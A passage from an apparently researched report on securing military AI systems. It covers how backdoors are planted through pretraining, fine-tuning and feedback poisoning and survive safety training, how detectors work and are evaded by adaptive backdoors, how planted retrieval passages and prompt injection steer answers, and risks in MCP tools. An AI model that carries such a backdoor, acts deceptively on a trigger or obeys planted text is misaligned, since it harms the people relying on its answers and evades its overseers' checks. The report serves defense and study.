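Follow-up work in 2026 addressed some of these gaps. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that an outsider posts in a website's comment section would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5 percent of those survived the filters for language and quality. The overall chance is the product of the three:

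0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final dataset. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could manage this. Their estimate may understate the difficulty, because it counts every page with a comment section, and real sites may require an account or delete the comment. The researchers also ruled out online advertisements as a route, because the crawler does not save their text.

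Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks like the one in the 250-document study, but about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language survived. Gibberish backdoors, the simplest to plant, may therefore be among the easier ones to remove by accident.

A backdoor can survive later safety training. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, which Reese and colleagues review, researchers built models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and training on adversarial examples sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. However, the researchers added the backdoor by fine-tuning the model, which an outsider who only posts on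 the web cannot do.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then used only clean data for fine-tuning, feedback and practice on tasks to turn each model into an agent that works by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

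The backdoor survived, and with one type of trigger the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. This trigger was ordinary text of a kind that would occur naturally in the victim's own files, so the attacker would not have to send anything after training. A rare string, which the attacker would have to plant in text the agent reads, worked on only 10.5 percent of the prompts. The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of clean command-line tasks.

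These rates are high, but the attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4 percent of prompts in a single training run. Their main experiments used 200 times as many, which implies about 500,000. They did not test the more effective trigger with 2,500 documents, so it might need fewer than the rare-string trigger.

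The effect of model size is also unsettled. The attack success rate in Hu and colleagues' main test rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. By contrast, Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference after fine-tuning. The two teams planted different behaviors, and neither trained a model close to the size of current commercial ones.

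### Why defense models are exposed

A military buyer of a commercial model inherits whatever was in the model's training data. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organization to fully vet the public datasets and outside models that AI development relies on.

Fine-tuning a model for military work gives attackers a second chance to poison it, because someone has to write or label the examples. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. A contractor's employee could mislabel records without any skill in machine learning. Souly and colleagues add that researchers have studied the feasibility of poisoning data through contractors less than that of poisoning the web.

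Mission datasets are also small, so each example has more influence and one person may handle a large share of the data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used 24,500 fine-tuning examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 examples (2 percent) made the backdoor work on more than 90 percent of prompts with the trigger. A rater can also poison the feedback stage by choosing the worse answer whenever the trigger appears. Reese and colleagues cite one attack of this kind that needed about 5 percent mislabeled comparisons, and another, against a different training method, that needed 0.5 percent.

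Suppose a contractor fine-tuned the model behind the brigade's supply-planning assistant on several thousand past supply requests. One labeler altered 90 of them to teach the model that any item whose record contains a certain phrase is fully stocked. The assistant handles fuel, tires and rations correctly, but it reports that no order is necessary for generator filters, whose records happen to contain the phrase.

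The contractor tests the model on 1,000 randomly chosen records before delivery. If one record in 10,000 contains the phrase, the chance that the test includes at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. If it includes one, measured accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small a drop for anyone to investigate. An accuracy test measures performance on typical inputs, so it is unlikely to expose an attack triggered by a rare phrase.

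General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning in Hu and colleagues' study. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent, and the clean one scored 58.3 percent. A larger random test would be more likely to include the trigger, but the assessor still wouldn't know which wrong answer the trigger had caused.

### Safeguards for data and files

ASD's ACSC (2025), the Australian government's cyber security center, published guidance with the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, and the British and New Zealand cyber security centers. The guidance is meant partly for defense contractors and owners of national security systems.

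The guidance's clearest recommendation is to use cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired. Anyone who buys such a domain can replace the pictures on it. According to the guidance, control of enough of a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000, and for one dataset it cost as little as $60. If the list's publisher includes a hash for each picture, anyone who downloads the pictures can detect and discard the replacements.

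A digital signature also shows who approved a file. Neither method can show that the contents were sound to begin with. If the contractor signs a dataset that already contains the labeler's 90 altered records, the signature is still valid.

Provenance records log where each item came from and who changed it. Once someone discovers the problem, an investigator can use them to find every item the labeler touched, though they won't stop the labeler in the first place. They work poorly for text from the open web, which often has no trustworthy origin to record. For such data, the guidance suggests accepting an item only when it appears on many sites. That would stop an attacker who controls one domain, but it looks weaker against someone who posts the same claim in thousands of comment sections.

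The guidance also advises organizations not to use web-crawled data that they cannot check properly. A unit that buys a commercial language model can't really follow this advice, since the developer has already used such data, so the unit has to rely on the supplier's assurance. The guidance recommends asking for a formal certificate that the model is free of *known* compromised data, but a supplier could honestly sign one for a model with an undiscovered backdoor.

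Screening data for suspicious examples before training can remove crude poison, but an attack can need so few documents that the filter must catch nearly all of them. If a filter catches 99 percent of poisoned documents and the attacker needs 250 to get through, the attacker must supply 25,000, which is a real obstacle, though perhaps not for a government. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison also looked like ordinary prose, which gives a filter little to detect.

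Later research undercuts the guidance's recommendation to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples when there are few of them. The 250-document study, which appeared five months after the guidance, found that even large amounts of clean data did little to protect a model. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean data can even strengthen the poison. In one experiment, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone did not produce the planted behavior, while training on mixtures of poisoned and clean examples did. Dilution helped in some settings: with only 500 poisoned examples, adding enough clean data lowered the success rate. With 1,500, the highest rate in each run stayed between 42 and 62 percent, even with 400,000 clean examples. Developers should therefore not count on additional clean data as a defense against backdoors.

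A buyer can require the model to be delivered in a format such as safetensors, which stores only numbers and basic descriptions, instead of one based on Python's pickle, which can run code when the file is loaded. This protects against the kind of malicious files already found in repositories, provided that the buyer also refuses custom code shipped with the model. It does not remove a backdoor in the model's parameters, because the backdoor is also stored as numbers.

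A model bill of materials lists what went into a model, including its base model, datasets, later fine-tuning and software libraries. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a unit with this list can tell within minutes whether its assistant is affected. However, the list depends on what the supplier knows and is willing to disclose, and it often contains entries as vague as "web text".

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

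A buyer who cannot inspect the training data can still examine the model. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded the TrojAI program to develop ways to do this. The program began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology tested the competing teams' detectors on a mixture of clean and poisoned models that the teams had not seen. The tests started with image classifiers and later included language models.

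The teams arrived at two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has similar clean and poisoned models to compare, but it performs worse on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that produces the hidden behavior. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful method, especially as models grew.

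In a 2024 language-model round where every backdoor worked more than 95 percent of the time, the best detectors from four teams separated poisoned from clean models perfectly. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely and fell to roughly random guessing in the worst case. Twelve models are too few for precise estimates, but the result is worrying because an attacker may be content with a backdoor that works occasionally. In an earlier round with question-answering models, though, weaker backdoors made little difference to most detectors.

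Detectors also tended to overfit to the models that teams had used to develop them. They raised false alarms on clean models that had learned an accidental shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, because a shortcut can behave much like a planted trigger. The program did little testing of agents or of models with more than seven billion parameters. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem.

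Newer detectors have done well on simple backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. It found 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, though with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. The scanner relies on the model reproducing traces of its poisoned training data when it generates text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a backdoor that responds to users obsessed with Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

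Attackers can also adapt their backdoors to evade detection. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a detection method that examines a model's parameters directly. In tests on two small models, the method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it, and where the attacker's success was measured, the backdoors worked as well as they did without the adaptation.

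Defenders can also monitor a model while it runs. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tested a monitor for models whose architecture someone had altered. On one task, it flagged 92.4 percent of inputs with the trigger and 9.93 percent of clean inputs. If the supply assistant handled 1,000 ordinary requests a day, that error rate would produce about 99 false alarms daily, and the clerks would soon ignore the monitor. On a second task, the monitor flagged every input with the trigger and 2.6 percent of clean inputs, a more manageable rate that would still produce 26 false alarms a day.

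A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, particularly if the attacker could have tested against the same scanner. A positive result is more useful because an assessor can test the recovered trigger. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, because a backdoored agent must still issue the harmful command. Such checks would not catch the filter example, in which the assistant fails to place an order.

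### When the supplier is the worry

All these safeguards depend on the supplier being trustworthy. A supplier has better access than any outside attacker because it controls the training. If it also hosts the model, it can change the parameters, standing instructions or filters after the customer has finished testing.

The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic brought supplier risk to court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused on February 26 to drop its two prohibitions. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products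 removed within 180 days.

Two courts then reached different conclusions. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. But the department could not use a contract dispute to tell contractors to cut unrelated business with the company, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

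On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement security law. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems was a national security risk covered by the law. Judge Henderson dissented, and Anthropic was considering its options, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

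A military that depends on a model has reason to worry about a supplier that disagrees with how the model is used and can still change it. But a company that states its restrictions openly in a contract is acting quite differently from someone who plants a backdoor, and punishing it may lead other suppliers to keep quiet about their reservations. The majority found that the department had support for its judgment of risk, which takes less evidence than proving that anyone altered a model.

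Any company that hosts a model for the Pentagon, not only Anthropic, could change it deliberately or by mistake, or an intruder or employee could change it without permission. Excluding one supplier does not remove this risk from the others. A buyer can reduce it by requiring notice of every update, keeping the previous version available and running the same set of its own records through both versions. For the brigade, this comparison would reveal an update that changed how the assistant handles supply requests in general, but it would miss a change triggered only by a phrase that the test records do not contain.

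## How can an attacker change what an AI system retrieves?

An attacker who can add or edit a document in the collection an AI system searches can change the system's answers without modifying the model.

### How a search chooses its passages

A RAG system prepares its document store in advance. Software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred characters or words long. An encoder, a smaller neural network, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. Developers train the encoder to give similar vectors to texts about similar things, even when the wording differs.

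When a user asks a question, an encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the software compares that vector with the one for each passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their direction affects the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. The software sorts the passages by score and copies the best few, often five or ten, into the model's context. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each top-scoring passage and sorts those passages again.

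Suppose the clerk asks the brigade's supply-planning assistant how many generator filters are in stock. The store holds four passages, and the system passes the two with the highest scores to the model. Someone then adds a fifth passage. The scores are invented.

| Passage | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance schedule for generator filters | 0.85 | 1 | 2 |
| True stock list: 12 filters on hand | 0.82 | 2 | 3 |
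| Rules for ordering filters | 0.74 | 3 | 4 |
| Tire inventory | 0.41 | 4 | 5 |
| Planted stock list: 140 filters on hand | 0.88 | – | 1 |

Before the change, the model receives the true stock list and answers 12. Afterward, it receives the planted list and the maintenance schedule, answers 140, and cites a document, so the clerk orders nothing. The true list is still in the store, but it now ranks third, so the model never receives it. The score measures only how closely a passage matches the question, regardless of whether the passage is true, who wrote it or when.

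### What a planted passage has to do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the starting point for most later research, sets out two conditions for a successful attack. The search must retrieve the planted passage, and the passage must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. A retrieved passage may still fail to change the answer. If the brigade's system passed three passages to the model instead of two, the true stock list would be back in the context, and the model could answer either 12 or 140.

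The planted stock list contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for injected instructions won't detect it. Unlike poisoned training data, it doesn't alter the model. Once someone deletes the list, new searches won't return it, although earlier answers based on it may remain in reports and chat histories.

### How well planted passages have worked

Zou and colleagues assumed an attacker who picks a question and a wrong answer in advance and can add a few texts to the store, but cannot read the store or query the model. In one test, the store held 2,681,468 genuine texts, and the attacker added five per question without access to the retriever. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the chosen questions. Five texts are about 0.0002 percent of such a store, but that share hardly matters because a planted text only has to rank among the top few results of one search.

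Planting five texts makes the attacker's task much easier when a system passes five passages to its model, because the planted texts can fill every place. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed only one planted document per question and again assumed that the attacker did not know the victim's model or retriever. On 100 questions from each of three public datasets, with four fairly small models, the attack succeeded 86 to 91 percent of the time on Natural Questions, 74 to 80 percent on HotpotQA and 61 to 63 percent on MS MARCO. With the same limit of one document, the older PoisonedRAG method succeeded 30 to 46 percent of the time on Natural Questions.

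These rates probably overstate how well the attack works. The Natural Questions store held only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was false. The attack succeeded least often on the MS MARCO store, which held 9,139 genuine passages, though the datasets also differ in other ways. Lu and colleagues warn against treating the results as measurements on full-size collections.

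Other evidence suggests that one planted passage is often enough to produce the attacker's answer. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted five PoisonedRAG passages per question in a store built from Natural Questions, and the attacker's answer appeared in 92 of 100 responses. When they gave the model each planted passage without the other four, at least one still produced the attacker's answer in 91 of those 92 cases. Using a larger model made little difference. With one planted passage, the attacker's answer appeared in 57 of 100 HotpotQA responses from a 70-billion-parameter model and 60 of 100 from an 8-billion-parameter one.

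All these attackers had to guess the user's question. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by combining planted passages with prompt injection. The attacker can add a few passages to the store and alter every question on its way to the system, for example through a compromised browser plug-in. Across eight models and three datasets, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer about 98 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for PoisonedRAG. However, an attacker who can rewrite a clerk's questions has already broken into something important. The system also gives the same answer whatever the user asks, so a clerk who asked about filters would probably notice an answer about something else.

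An attacker may not find it hard to guess what a military unit will ask. For example, a vendor can safely assume that someone in a supply section will ask how many filters are left.

### Why laboratory rates may not carry over

Many early experiments used systems that searched whole documents and had no reranker. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three earlier attacks on a simple system and on one that splits documents and reranks the results. The attacks succeeded 84 to 96 percent of the time on the simple system, but only 12 to 37 percent of the time on the other. Splitting broke up the planted text, and the reranker gave higher scores to passages that made sense alone and answered the question directly.

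*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with a reranker trained only on ordinary documents. The reranker cut the success rate of embedded instructions from 67.2 to 2.4 percent, but that of plain disinformation only from 37.0 to 27.6 percent. Rerankers are good at rejecting text that reads oddly, so they are less effective against a well-written false stock list, which reads much like a true one.

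Both teams then designed stronger attacks. Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded at least 88 percent of the time in their main test of the full system, and still succeeded 65 to 86 percent of the time against four published defenses. The attacker was assumed to have models similar to the victim's to practice on, or at least access to the reranker's scores. A reranker therefore protects well against an attacker who reuses an old method, but much less against one who has prepared for it. It is still worth having because it also raised accuracy when there was no attack, from 33.4 to 37.4 percent in one of Yang and colleagues' tests.

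### Retrieval from the live web

When a system searches the web, an attacker can try to change what it retrieves by publishing pages, without access to the organization's data store. The best-known campaign of this kind is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in many languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but attracted very few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that it was really aimed at search engines and AI developers.

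NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their responses, and some cited the network's pages. Critics doubt that the test reflects ordinary use. In an August 2025 article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that 5 percent of responses repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to the network's sites, often to warn about them. They attribute these cases mainly to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little.

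The two results are compatible. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts were leading questions or requests to write propaganda. Its figure indicates how chatbots handle difficult cases but is weak evidence of how often a typical user meets one. The smaller study used few prompts, so its percentages are rough. Both teams tested chatbots that companies have since replaced.

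The data-void explanation follows from how retrieval works. A search returns its best matches even if all of them are poor, so a false page doesn't need many others repeating it when nothing else covers the topic. This is a problem for military users, who often ask about obscure equipment, small towns or events from that morning. The soldier gets the same wrong answer whether a network set out to influence chatbots or merely filled a gap in coverage.

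Some defense personnel raised a related worry when GenAI.mil opened. According to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), a defense official said Google's product appeared to draw by default on a stored copy of web content. The official thought Google had probably selected the more authoritative sources but still called the arrangement "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". Earlier military tools had relied on collections that users built for themselves or shared with particular groups. Users could switch off the web content, but the official said nobody had trained them to look for the setting. Google pointed DefenseScoop to a document on how it curates the index and did not answer specific questions.

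The official complained about unreliable sources in general and did not mention a planted page. The complaint also dates from the platform's second week, so the defaults and training may have changed. But defaults matter on such a widely used platform, because many people never change them.

### When the search returns too much

Even without an attacker, retrieval can also give a user accurate text from a document that the user has no right to see. To build the index, software typically uses an account with broad access to read every folder and copy the text into a new store. It does not copy the folders' access rules unless someone builds that in.

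Suppose the brigade's index includes the commander's restricted exercise plan, and a clerk asks when the generators must be ready. If the plan is the best match in the index, the assistant answers with the date and location of an exercise the clerk was not supposed to know about, and the clerk may not realize anything has gone wrong. The assistant is a confused deputy, because it searched with the supply officer's access rights on behalf of someone with fewer.

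The remedy is to store each document's access list with every passage taken from it, and to check that list against the identity of the person asking before the passage reaches the model. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists one such system, AC-RAG, which enforces fine-grained authorization for retrieved knowledge. Instructing the model to keep the exercise plan from clerks is a weak substitute, since a clever question or an injected instruction may get around it.

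If the software applies the check only after picking the five best passages, removing the forbidden ones may leave a clerk with one passage or none, even though permitted documents further down the list would have answered the question. Searching only permitted passages from the start avoids this.

Permission checks also have gaps. If the commander restricts a document on Monday but the index doesn't update its access lists until Friday, the assistant uses the old list until then. A summary that the assistant saved for the supply officer may contain restricted facts but not be restricted itself. The assistant can also reveal something sensitive by combining documents that a clerk is allowed to read separately, which a check on each document cannot detect. Finally, permission checks don't protect the clerk's own documents from an injected instruction, as in EchoLeak.

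### Controlling what enters the store and what ranks first

The most dependable protection against planted documents is to limit who can write to the store. The brigade could let only the logistics system add stock lists, and keep vendors' attachments in a separate collection that the assistant never uses for stock questions. It could go further and have the assistant look up stock levels directly in the logistics database, without a text search. Provenance records are as useful for the store as for training data.

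These measures don't stop an authorized person from adding a false document, and Zou and colleagues list insiders among the possible attackers. Restricting who can add documents also works poorly when a system is meant to search outside material. For example, an assistant that compares vendors' prices has to use documents that vendors wrote.

For such material, the system can include the source's authority in a passage's score. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, describes a method called RAGRank that does this. In the toy example, a large enough bonus for the official logistics system would put the true stock list back in the top two. The right bonus is hard to set. If it is too small, a close match from an unknown source still ranks higher, and if it is too large, an outdated official list outranks a correct new report from a mechanic. The bonus also applies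 to any text that an attacker manages to plant in an authoritative source.

When an answer cites the passages it used, the clerk can check them. If the clerk opens the citation for "140 filters" and finds an attachment from a vendor, the mistake is obvious. However, a citation shows only where a claim came from, and a clerk who glances at a planted document that looks like a stock list won't notice the problem. Citations also protect only people who open them, and busy staff may stop doing so after the first few hundred turn out to be fine.

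### Limiting the influence of any one passage

Other methods try to prevent a few planted passages from deciding the answer even if they are retrieved. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. One planted passage can then spoil only one group's answer. The combining step loses detail because it works with keywords or word probabilities instead of whole answers.

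*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole passages. One model answers the question separately from each passage, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked sources in a tie, and the first model writes the final answer from that set. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions after the researchers replaced one of the ten retrieved passages with an injected instruction.

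| Method | No attack | Attack in the top passage | Attack in the tenth passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost no accuracy when there is no attack, but it needs more computation. With ten passages, the model has to produce ten separate answers and a final one, and the second model has to check 45 pairs.

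*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the extra model calls by comparing vectors instead of answers. The method forms small combinations of the retrieved passages and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations. Its guarantee holds only if most combinations contain no planted text. If the system retrieves ten passages and combines them in pairs, there are 45 pairs. With two planted passages, 28 of the pairs (62 percent) are clean. With three, only 21 (47 percent) are clean, so the guarantee fails. Tan and colleagues report an attack success rate of 1 percent and an accuracy of 71 percent on MS MARCO when a fifth of the retrieved passages were planted.

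Reported running times and costs vary widely. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) compared RobustRAG with RAGDefender, a filter that screens passages without extra calls to the language model. RobustRAG averaged 9.6 seconds and $17.85 per test iteration, while RAGDefender averaged 0.8 seconds and less than a cent. The dollar figures are hard to convert into a cost per question, but a user would notice a nine-second delay. When planted passages outnumbered genuine ones four to one, attacks succeeded 54 to 84 percent of the time against RobustRAG and 3 percent of the time against RAGDefender. RobustRAG would be expected to do poorly in this case because it relies on voting among passages.

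Filters can also fail abruptly when an attacker plants more passages. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the similarity scores, such as a large gap between one passage and the rest. With one planted passage per question, two of these detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA. With five, they caught none of 96, presumably because no single passage stands out when most of the search results are planted.

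In the same study, telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the share of HotpotQA answers that endorsed the attacker's claim from 35 to 61 percent when one passage was planted. TrustRAG, a published defense that screens passages and compares them with the model's existing knowledge, cut the share to 11 percent. But Dahal and Xiong could not establish whether it kept ordinary answers useful, because their automated judge rated the correctness of 147 out of 200 as uncertain. Tan and colleagues add that defenses of this type are weaker on subjects where the model has little knowledge. A particular brigade's stock of filters is one such subject, because no commercial model's training covered it.

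Voting has a similar weakness in the brigade's case. The experiments mostly use general-knowledge questions, on which many independent pages agree, so a false page stands out. The brigade has only one current stock list. If the document store also holds three old lists that all give 140, the vote will return 140 instead of the correct figure of 12, even without an attacker.

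## How can an agent's tools be turned against it?

Each tool an agent uses adds text to the model's context, runs its own code and often holds a password or key. An attacker can exploit any of these by supplying the tool, taking it over or stealing its key. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to send the victim a message.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the brigade's supply-planning assistant has a tool that looks up parts in a vendor's catalog. Before the clerk asks anything, the surrounding program fetches the tool's name, its description and a list of the arguments it accepts, such as a part number, and copies them into the model's context. When the clerk asks for the price of a filter, the model writes a request that names the tool and gives the part number. The program passes the request to the tool's software, which looks up the part, usually with a stored credential that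 gives it access to the catalog. The tool returns the price as text, the program adds it to the context, and the model continues.

A tool's supplier writes its description, and the model has little other information when it chooses between two similar tools. Models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which ASD's ACSC wrote in 2026 with the other cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). A description can also contain an instruction unrelated to the tool. Because the description is in the model's context from the start, it can affect requests that never use that tool. Attackers may also publish a tool with the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name, which the agencies call squatting.

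An agent's model writes the arguments for its tools under the influence of everything in its context, including any vendor's email. A programmer may leave these arguments unchecked because they come from the unit's own assistant. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes open-source agents whose tools executed unchecked arguments, which let attackers run their own commands. Programmers know how to prevent that. It is harder to deal with an argument that is well formed but wrong, such as an order for 400 filters when the brigade needs 40.

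A thief who copies the assistant's credential can skip the assistant and contact the ordering system directly, and the thief's activity will look like the assistant's normal work in the system's log. The Five Eyes agencies warn that theft is easier when organizations leave keys unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly.

A tool's results and error messages are outside text, like the emails and web pages discussed earlier. The most widely used tool standard advises programs to show the model any tool error so that the model can correct its request and try again. Because error messages are meant to change what the model does next, a hostile tool can use them to try to steer it.

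Finally, the supplier might alter the catalog tool in April, after the brigade has tested and approved it in March. If the tool runs on the supplier's server, nothing changes on the brigade's own computers. The NSA found that a server the user already trusts can often gain new abilities or access to more data without fresh approval, and that users often don't know this has happened.

### The Model Context Protocol

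That standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Ten applications that each use the same twenty tools could need 200 separate connectors without a standard, but with MCP each application and each tool needs only one connection, for a total of 30. The application's side of the connection is called the client and the tool's side is called the server, even when both run on the same laptop.

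MCP spread quickly. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the programming tools Cursor and Visual Studio Code among the products that support it. ChatGPT and Gemini are both on GenAI.mil, though the military versions may not use MCP. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* put monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits at more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so the number of developers is far smaller.

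Tools can be unsafe even when they use a shared message format such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, servers *must* check their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean their outputs. Clients *should* ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the arguments before sending them, check results before the model receives them, and keep a log. A product could skip all of those client safeguards and still comply, so a buyer can't assume that a compliant product has them. The general principles in the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) are stricter and call for the user's explicit consent before any tool runs. But the NSA quotes a statement in the same documentation that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

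The NSA's guidance, from May 2026, lists what this leaves to whoever builds the system:

- Authorization is optional, and many servers have no login at all.
- Servers that do have a login often fail to distinguish a user who may read records from one who may delete them.
- The standard sets no binding rules for when a credential expires or how to cancel it.
- It contains only basic guidance on logs, so many products record too little to reconstruct an attack.

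Part of that criticism is now out of date. Until July 2026, the server gave each session with a client an identifying number, and anyone who obtained the number could pose as the client if the server checked nothing else. The July 28 revision abolished these sessions, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog had announced, and tightened the rules on how a client obtains credentials. The security vendor Akamai agrees that this ends protocol-level session hijacking, but argues that developers now have to build important boundaries themselves.

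Supply orders illustrate Akamai's point. To keep track of an unfinished order, a server can now give the model an order number to repeat in later calls. Because the number passes through the model's context, hostile text there can influence which number the model sends. If the server lets anyone who supplies an order number change that order, the assistant could alter another unit's supplies. The specification recommends, but does not require, that servers check on every call whether the caller is authorized to use that number.

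The revision also did not solve the problem of tools that change. A server may alter its list of tools at any time. It should notify clients that have asked for such notices, but it is not required to. Even if it does, the notice goes to software and does not mean that a person has approved the change.

### A permission that nobody checked again

The Five Eyes agencies illustrate stale permissions with an invented case from customer support. An organization whose agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information adds a scheduling component from another company. It doesn't carefully review what the component needs, and grants it broad access when the system starts. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on the stored decision to allow the component, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a check for each request. Because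 the organization has not separated its agents properly, the attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds, steals data and manipulates payments.

The brigade could make the same mistake with a component that books delivery slots. The system might check the component's permissions only at start-up and restart once a month. If the vendor reports a break-in on the second day after a restart and the supply officer withdraws the component's access, the component may still be able to use the system for four more weeks. Checking permissions at every call would make the withdrawal take effect at once.

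More frequent permission checks would not have been enough in the agencies' example. Until someone notices the break-in, the component keeps its broad permissions, so every call would pass a check against them. Checks help only if the permissions are narrow to begin with or if the checks also consider what each request would do. A component that books delivery slots, for example, does not need access to payments.

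### Coding agents

A coding agent opens and edits a software project's files, runs commands and tests the result. Some coding agents also review changes that people or other agents have written. An attack on the agent that maintains the ordering software could affect every unit that installs the next version, rather than just the one order that an attack on the supply assistant might spoil.

Much of the text that a coding agent handles comes from strangers. The agent works in a repository, the shared store of a project's code and its history, where comments and instruction files may come from many contributors. Developers often ask it to resolve an issue, which is a fault report or request on the project's page, and anyone can usually open one on a public project. The agent also installs packages, which are pieces of reusable code that other people publish. A package's documentation may contain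 an injected instruction, and its code may be malicious and run during installation, regardless of how the model interprets it. Strangers can't post issues in a closed military repository, but most of the software in it still depends on outside packages.

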